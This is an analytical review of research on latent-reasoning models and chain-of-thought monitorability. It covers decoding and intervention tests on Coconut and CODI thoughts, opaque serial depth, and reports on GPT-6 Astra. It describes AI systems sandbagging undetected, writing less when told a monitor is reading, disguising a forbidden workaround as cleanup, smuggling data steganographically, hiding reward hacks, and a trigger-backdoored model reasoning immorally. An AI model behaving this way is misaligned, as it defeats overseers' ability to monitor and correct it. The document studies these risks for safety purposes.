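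An automated version of this check searched the ten most likely tokens at each position for a complete solution, with every number appearing before any result that depends on it. Among problems the GPT-2 Coconut model answered correctly, the search found the dataset's own solution 54% of the time. This rose to 65% when the search accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when it could also take numbers from the question. For the other three models, the search found a valid solution for 65% to 71% of correctly answered problems when it could take numbers from the question, but only 8% to 17% when it could not.

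The allowance is reasonable, since the model can also read the question. But it makes the test much easier, because in a two-step problem the search has to find only one intermediate number. Chance still explains little of the result. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to five other problems of the same length, they found at least one of those solutions only 2% to 8% of the time.

Decoding was less successful on longer problems. In the workshop version, the recovery rate for Coconut fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems, and the rate for CODI fell from 85% to 20%. The five-step rates come from only 13 problems for Coconut and 20 for CODI, but the trend is discouraging for oversight because a plan worth monitoring would probably take more than two steps.

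Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined some of the failures and found no sign of a completely unfamiliar method. One model had combined two additions into one, so its solution was valid but missing from the list. Another had represented 30% as "30" where the list had 30/100. In a third problem, the decoded text lacked the intermediate result 6 + 15 = 21, yet the model got the next result, 84, right. It may have calculated (6 + 15) × 4 in one step, or it may have stored 21 in a form that decoded to "210" and "2100". A monitor would need to know which, because in the second case the model was using a value that had been decoded incorrectly.

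The search requires a known solution, which a monitor wouldn't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also built a method that guesses which calculation produced each decoded number and tests the guess by changing the question. If the decoded 30 comes from 10 × 3, changing the 3 in the question to a 4 should change the decoded number to 40. For GPT-2 Coconut, they found a complete chain for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. Wrong answers had complete chains much less often, by up to 62 percentage points. Coconut's rate was up to 49 points lower with Llama-3.2-1B than with GPT-2, but CODI's hardly changed.

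*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared the thoughts of Coconut and CODI models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with the hidden states of models that write out their reasoning. Applying a linear map to the thoughts raised their cosine similarity to the hidden states at the end of written steps by 0.61. The simplest text decoder did worse, with its top token matching the written step only 38% of the time. A trained reader may therefore recover more information about the written steps than the output table does, as step 3 of the argument would predict.

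Sensible text decoded from hidden states is still weak evidence about how a model reasons, because it can appear even when the proposed mechanism is absent. Aswal and colleagues found that the pause-token model's hidden states decoded to the expected intermediate results more often than CODI's did, although the pause-token model never feeds those states back as input. They also repeated a test that Hao and colleagues had used to suggest that Coconut explores several routes through a ProsQA puzzle at once. The pause-token model showed the same pattern, and the mixed-stage Coconut model showed the opposite.

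### Whether the model uses what decodes

To find out whether a model uses a decoded value, researchers have to change the value and see whether the answer changes. The research sprint did this with templated problems, such as a team of 3 that recruits 5 people and then has each member recruit 2 more. The CODI model stored the first intermediate result, 8, in its third thought and the second, 16, in its fifth. Accuracy didn't change when either thought was replaced with an average of thoughts from other problems with the same value, but it fell when the average came from problems with different values. Putting a new value in the fifth thought sometimes produced the answer that followed from that value. This is good evidence that this small model uses the decoded numbers, at least on problems with a fixed structure.

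Aswal and colleagues tested this more broadly by copying activations from one problem into a run on another. On GSM8k, copying all the thoughts moved Coconut's and CODI's outputs back towards the original answer more than copying the prompt's activations did. On ProsQA, copying the thoughts had almost no effect.

Larger models seem to depend less on their thoughts. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason either with five Coconut thoughts or in writing. They then swapped the reasoning between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

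| Model | Written reasoning, original | Written reasoning, swapped | Thoughts, original | Thoughts, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

Replacing a model's thoughts with those from another question hardly affected accuracy, though it changed 8% to 23% of individual answers. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then altered hidden states just enough to make a harmful request look harmless. Altering the written reasoning this way got the two Llama models to comply in 50% and 58% of cases, while altering the thoughts succeeded in at most 10% of cases in any model. So a probe may detect a property in a thought even though the model barely uses that property.

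Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders, but they trained their models on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found thoughts to be almost unnecessary. That training put little pressure on the models to learn to use their thoughts, and nothing in MMLU would have taught them to.

Chang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that thoughts hold transferable reasoning plans. Their measurements support this only in part:

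| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Replace all thoughts with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace written reasoning with that from another problem | 95.0% |
| Turn an early thought towards a vector that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early thought one step along the gradient for the correct answer | 24.1% |

If the thoughts contained a plan the model relied on, substituting a plan from another problem should change far more than 2.5% of answers. Substitution also did less damage than removal, which suggests the model needs something in those positions, but the specific content matters little.

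The last row matters more for the argument about training. A single small step along the gradient changed more than twice as many answers as deleting every thought. These models therefore respond to directions in their thoughts that they normally use little. This corresponds to a receiver's weight $b$ well above zero in the one-bit example, so the models could probably learn to use these directions quickly under gradient training.

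Aswal and colleagues found something similar. For each thought, they identified the few directions in which a change affected the loss most. On GSM8k, deleting these directions lowered accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions did not. On ProsQA, deleting them did not lower accuracy, but strongly amplifying them changed the answers of the Coconut and pause-token models more often than amplifying random directions did. Pathwise gradients would act mainly in these sensitive directions, so measuring how well the output table reads them would directly test step 3.

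### Chess and the role of the weights

Most of these models learned by imitation. *The Weight of Silence* instead follows one model through a reinforcement-learning stage. It trained Qwen3-14B to explain and choose chess moves, replaced part of the written explanation with four continuous thoughts, and then rewarded legal and strong moves. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, although the moves were no stronger. The same tests of the thoughts, run before and after reinforcement learning, gave these results on 100 chess positions:

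| What the thought positions contain | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed average vector | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The 58% comes from a second evaluation of the model that scored 61%. Replacing the thoughts with a vector containing no information about the board made no difference. The paper concludes that latent training improved the model mainly by changing its weights and that the model doesn't use its thoughts as a scratchpad.

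The thoughts contained little useful information. Across different boards, thoughts at the same position had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity still differ by 14% of their length, so the thoughts could still encode something about the board. However, a text decoder that predicted the next chess piece in written explanations about 94% of the time found nothing coherent in the thoughts. The replacement tests are stronger evidence because they would have detected any content that affected whether moves were legal, even if a decoder couldn't read it.

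However, the reinforcement stage sent no gradient into the thoughts, so it didn't test the mechanism in step 2. A second run replaced each thought with a sampled token and used the straight-through method to pass a gradient through it, but reached only 50% legal moves. Because that run used discrete tokens and a biased gradient, it doesn't show what a direct gradient into continuous thoughts would do. Each result also comes from a single training run.

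Another reinforcement-trained model, Switch, produced similar results on maths problems. *The Weight of Silence* reports that replacing Switch's thoughts with zeros reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.3% on problems it had solved using them, while replacing them with random vectors of the right length reduced it by 9.5 points. The Switch paper took this as evidence that the model needs its thoughts. That interpretation is compatible with the chess model not needing its thoughts if models can learn to use thoughts on some tasks and ignore them on others. But the drop to 33.3% isn't good evidence of use, because the chess model's performance also collapsed when it was given zeros, even though its thoughts carried nothing it needed.

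### SIM-CoT and what its decoder constrains

Developers can also try to make thoughts readable during training. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, add a second language model, the auxiliary decoder, which receives one thought at a time and has to write out the corresponding step of the solution. If $z_k$ is the $k$th thought and $s_k$ the written step, the total loss is

$$\mathcal L = \lambda_{\text{step}}\Big(-\sum_k \log p_\phi(s_k\mid z_k)\Big) + \lambda_{\text{ans}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{ans}},$$

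where $p_\phi$ is the probability the decoder gives to the step and $\mathcal L_{\text{ans}}$ is the usual loss on the answer. Gradients from the first term flow through the decoder into the thoughts, so the model learns to put each step where the decoder can find it. The decoder isn't needed to run the model afterwards, but researchers can keep it to translate the thoughts.

Wei and colleagues designed the auxiliary decoder to stabilise training. When they gave Coconut five latent steps instead of the usual three, accuracy fell as low as 12.5%, and the thoughts became nearly identical and decoded mostly to numbers. With the decoder, training remained stable with up to eight steps. Adding the decoder to Coconut raised GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k from 36.6% to 44.8%, above the 42.7% for written reasoning. Adding it to CODI on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised accuracy from 61.1% to 64.1%,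 still below the 71.7% for written reasoning. At least for grade-school maths, thoughts can be made more readable without becoming less useful.

The decoder's loss guarantees that a thought contains a certain amount of information about its step. If $H(s_k)$ is the uncertainty about the step before anyone sees the thought, then

$$I(z_k;s_k)\;\ge\; H(s_k)-\mathbb E\big[-\log p_\phi(s_k\mid z_k)\big].$$

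If a step has 12 bits of uncertainty and the decoder's average loss is 2 bits, the thought carries at least 10 bits about the step. This doesn't limit how much other information the thought can carry. Directions the decoder ignores can hold extra content, as can directions that a penalty doesn't read.

The loss doesn't require the model to use the step either. The model could store a correct step in each thought for the decoder but work out the answer by attending to the question instead. The accuracy gains suggest that the thoughts became more useful, but as with Coconut on ProsQA, some of the gain could come from the extra training signal.

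The auxiliary decoder might also miss misbehaviour if it were used as a monitor, because it is a full language model trained only to write correct solution steps. If a thought contained both a correct step and a plan to rig the tests, the decoder would probably write only the correct step. Training it on examples of misbehaviour might help, but developers would have to anticipate the kinds of misbehaviour, as they do with probes.

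### Whether a thought carries anything else

The research sprint came closest to testing for additional content. When the researchers replaced the model's representations of the numbers in the question with averages, it almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original thoughts brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Thoughts averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values did just as well, so the model didn't need anything else the original thoughts may have contained to solve these problems. But the test measured only answers to maths problems, so it would have missed content that affects some other behaviour.

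*Ulterior Motives* deliberately trains extra content into the thoughts. It uses 12,000 short social dilemmas, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. A GPT-2 model learned these with Coconut's staged method, and two special tokens in the prompt determined which reasoning and action it had to learn. The paper calls the model "armed" when the first token is present, because adding the second makes it behave immorally.

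| Tokens in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Moral actions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming token | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| Release token | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

The paper trained linear probes to distinguish thoughts produced with both tokens from thoughts produced with the release token alone. It then tested whether the probes could distinguish prompts with only the arming token from prompts with neither token, since the model acts nearly the same on both. Chance accuracy was 50%. The probe on the first thought was right 89.4% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily to 58.3% by the sixth thought. The paper interprets this as the model planning something immoral early on and then suppressing the plan.

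A simpler explanation is that the probe detects traces of the arming token, which is present in one condition and absent in the other in both the training pair and the test pair. A probe that detected only these traces would also succeed, and its accuracy might fall in the same way, as the traces faded over later thoughts. The choice of pairs only rules out a probe that detects the release token. A better control would be a third token that is paired in training with moral reasoning and moral actions. If the probe also flagged thoughts produced with that token, it would be detecting tokens rather than immoral reasoning.

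The behavioural results suggest that the thoughts contribute to the immoral actions. With both tokens present, the model still acted morally 43.7% of the time when it had two thoughts, but only 12.4% when it had six. But the extra positions might have this effect regardless of what they contain, as pause tokens sometimes do.

The experiment shows that a small Coconut model can learn to encode a distinction in its continuous thoughts that its actions barely reveal, and that a linear probe can detect it. This is some evidence that gradient training can hide information more easily in continuous thoughts than in sampled tokens. It provides almost no evidence about whether such hiding occurs in practice, because the training data specified when the reasoning should be immoral. The experiment also didn't test whether a text decoder would miss the distinction, and the model had no monitor to evade.

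The other models were under even less training pressure to hide information. The largest has 14 billion parameters, most use six thoughts or fewer, and their training rewarded correct answers or legal moves. Most also learned from written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest this may be why the models' thoughts decode so well. Models that learn to reason in vectors during pretraining, or mainly from rewards, might be under much less pressure to organise their thoughts like text.

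Finding no hidden content in these models is therefore weak evidence about a latent reasoning model trained against a monitor.

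## Evidence from deployed models

As far as outsiders know, the leading deployed models still write a token between reasoning steps, so the argument about continuous thoughts applies only to the computation before each token. In September 2026, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra prompted a dispute about how much hidden reasoning a model can do in that computation.

### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, two days before OpenAI published Astra's safety report, *The Information* reported that the model now uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. The report cited an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Running the same layers several times gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model and lets it do more work before it has to write anything down. Ryan Greenblatt, who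 had searched for hidden codes in GPT-3.5-Turbo, said that if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do little reasoning in one step, so a model at most twice as deep should still need to write out much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not explain how Astra reaches its depth. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence, and that OpenAI referred back to his reply when asked for more detail.

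This didn't satisfy critics who think a developer should never trade away any monitorability for performance, because the next developer may trade away more. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that people on both sides, including Pachocki and Greenblatt, had signed the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues. That paper asked developers to report on this kind of change.

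### Looped layers and continuous thoughts

Suppose a model runs a block of 60 layers twice before producing each token. The first pass outputs a vector that the second takes as input, and backpropagation goes through both passes, so steps 2 and 3 of the argument apply within these 120 layers.

The model then samples a token, which ends the gradient path through its output, as in any text-reasoning model. Generating 100 tokens involves 100 stretches of 120 layers, separated by readable tokens. If the same model produced 100 continuous thoughts instead, the layers would form a single stretch of 12,000.

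Looping doesn't necessarily make a model deeper. In Redwood Research's example, two runs through 60 layers replace a 120-layer model, which leaves the depth about the same. The worry is that a developer can later raise the number of runs from two to twenty without building a larger model.

This comparison depends on which earlier computations attention can read. If the first round at a new position could read what the last round computed at the previous position, hidden work could continue from token to token without going through the text, giving the model something close to a chain of continuous thoughts alongside its written one. Pachocki's limit rules this out if "depth" means the longest path through a whole answer, but not if it means the depth of a single step.

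### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed comparing such designs by their opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through a readable bottleneck, such as a written token. In an ordinary transformer, this depth grows in proportion to the number of layers.

Redwood Research developed a version that one can calculate from a model's design before training starts. It breaks the computation into operations that each combine two numbers. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ numbers in the hidden state and $n$ tokens of context, the depth is roughly

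$$D \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 17\big).$$

The logarithms appear because adding up $n$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. With 100 layers, a hidden state of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens, this gives a depth of $100 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 8{,}600$. Doubling the context adds 100. Running the layers twice doubles the depth to 17,200, and feeding back 100 continuous thoughts instead raises it to 860,000. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

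Under this definition, a token counts as readable only if the model learned its meaning from human text or similar material and training treats the sampling step as non-differentiable. A developer who sent a straight-through gradient back into the written reasoning would remove the bottleneck, even though the model still wrote words. Even fluent descriptions from a natural language autoencoder don't count if training has strongly optimized them to encode activations. The definition therefore assumes that step 1 is broadly right.

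This depth measure is an upper limit on the sequential work a model can do without writing it down, and a model may use little of it. It also doesn't capture most of what training does to text. Reinforcement learning can garble the written reasoning or teach the model to leave things out without changing the depth. For example, training did not increase the depth of the Python model that learned to hide 98.6% of its hacks. A model also needs very little depth to pass a short secret through attention. Redwood Research adds that the measure can fail to detect when deeply recurrent models switch from text to vectors in their messages to each other, and recommends using it alongside tests of what models can do without writing.

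Pachocki's figure is hard to interpret even with this definition, because GPT-4's depth isn't public and "within a factor of two" covers a range from half that depth to twice it. If the same limit holds for GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra, Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol. Redwood Research argues that even a doubling through loops would equal years of growth at the pace of ordinary text-reasoning models.

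### Shorter reasoning and harder sums

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. For most reasoning lengths, a monitor given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol. A monitor given only the actions did better on Astra, but one given both generally did worse.

Most of the decrease comes from Astra writing less. Its chains are shorter, often omit the evidence a monitor needs, and are more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, much of the gap disappeared for longer chains. It remained in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In these tests, the added information changed Astra's answers, but the reason in its chain seemed independent of that information. In some coding tasks, Astra also described a forbidden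 workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rule.

Astra can write less because it can do more in its activations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models competition maths problems and had them answer immediately. It estimated that Astra succeeds half the time on problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, and Sol on problems that take 3.6 minutes, but warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December results, gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most 6 for models tested before it. Minutes of human work don't convert into layers, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the jump came from extra depth.

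OpenAI also tested whether Astra can hide reasoning that it has to write down. The model had to work on a software task while secretly solving a maths problem and including the answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them as side tasks, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions detected the side task every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text.

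We would expect this from the depth limit. Writing 1,000 tokens gives a model 1,000 passes through its layers, while running those layers twice before a token gives it only two. But the test may have been easier to monitor than real use, because the monitor was set up to look for irrelevant maths. A model with a harmful plan could also write down the innocent-looking parts, such as a timetable or a list of files, and keep only the incriminating decision in its activations.

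But a deployed text model can already use steganography to send a short message containing a value it has, at least when its instructions call for it. In one test, Astra and Sol had to smuggle confidential figures out in a document. Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used acrostics, image captions and figure labels. This matches the finding by Schulz and colleagues that hidden messages are much easier to teach than hidden reasoning.

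Astra sometimes wrote less of its reasoning without being told to hide it. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy system and checked how many successful attacks a monitor could detect from the chain of thought alone. The monitor caught all of them when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. When the prompt said that a monitor was reading the chain of thought, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer. Some successful attacks had no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every attack. Small models also learned to omit their reasoning in the experiments where the reward included a monitor, but this test doesn't show that Astra learned to do so that way.

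### Control over the written reasoning

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had published more reassuring results in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often wrote in the chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to break it. Telling them about a monitor increased compliance only slightly. One 7-billion-parameter model's compliance rate fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on maths.

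If models can't shape their reasoning on request, they probably can't disguise it from a monitor either. OpenAI concluded that models' control over their reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but said that nobody understood why this control was so low or whether it would stay low.

It didn't stay low. On the question-answering part of the same tests, and for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the scores were:

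| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier maximum of 15.4%, because longer chains are harder to control and this table covers only one range of lengths. The growth across the three models is still clear. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It filled its chain with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

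Astra's control over its chain of thought also helped it hide deliberate failure. OpenAI told it to fail some questions about dangerous knowledge on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study that uses two proxies for monitorability: what a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control one. Some changes in architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as did lower perplexity in the base model, the version that has only learned to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are. A value of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning and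 training on data written by other models could both increase control. The researchers call the proxies imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they get more capable.

The link with perplexity is bad news because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and argues that changes such as looping can add to the effect. The trend also extends beyond one company. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

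The two OpenAI studies seem to disagree about reinforcement learning. In the earlier study, reinforcement learning reduced control. In the later one, it could increase control, and OpenAI found that Astra's control rose especially during this stage. Both may be right, because the earlier finding comes from a small model trained only on maths, and Astra's training was presumably far more varied. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki suggests another reason. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. This would be a large-scale version of the feedback spillover seen in small models, where penalising the answer also changed the chain of thought. Nobody has published a test of this explanation on Astra.

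OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's increase in control, the first proxy. But the later study links some architectural changes to the second proxy, reasoning without a chain of thought, which looping should affect most. Looping could therefore have contributed to Astra's short and empty chains without affecting control. Redwood Research says the cause of the decline is unclear and considers the public evidence consistent with a significant contribution from greater depth.

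### Strange words in o3's reasoning

Text can also become less readable without any change in architecture. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues published passages from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 in which words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" repeatedly appear where they make no ordinary sense. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* reproduces one passage and leaves open whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

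There is no sign that anyone trained a code into o3. Outcome rewards don't penalize strange wording, so odd habits can persist or spread by accident. o3's wording is a counterexample to the idea that pretraining on human text keeps the chain of thought in plain English, but it is weaker evidence of hidden information. Steganography should look innocent, and these passages are conspicuous. The strange words might also have no effect on the model's answers. One could test this by replacing them with ordinary words, letting the model continue from the edited text, and checking whether its answers get worse.

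Astra shows a milder version of the same drift. AISI found that its reasoning is more compressed than Sol's and more often includes phrases with no clear meaning, although a reader can generally follow the reasoning. AISI expects that some of these phrases, but not all, would make sense with more context.

### What outsiders can't observe

A monitor may catch less because the model is deeper, because it was better pretrained, because it has learned to control its text, or because its training penalized revealing text. All four produce short, uninformative chains of thought, so a reader can't tell from the chains which one is responsible. Finding out would require training two versions of the same model, for example with and without looping, and comparing them. Only the developer can do that at Astra's scale.

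Even a developer may not know what its training rewarded. OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, but it later disclosed that it had accidentally done so for several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini. Nobody outside the company could have discovered this from the models' text. OpenAI's analysis found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research reviewed the disclosure in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and found that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

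Outsiders also have less access than OpenAI does. They can't repeat the tests in which Astra ran without a chain of thought, since OpenAI has no current plans to offer that mode. Users see only summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of these summaries were missing in AISI's long simulated cyberattacks.

The vectors themselves are harder to examine. OpenAI's published monitorability tests for Astra all rely on text or actions, and the company lists activation-based monitoring among the alternatives it is still investigating. If Astra does loop its layers, no one has published measurements of what passes from one round to the next, or of how much of it a text decoder would miss.
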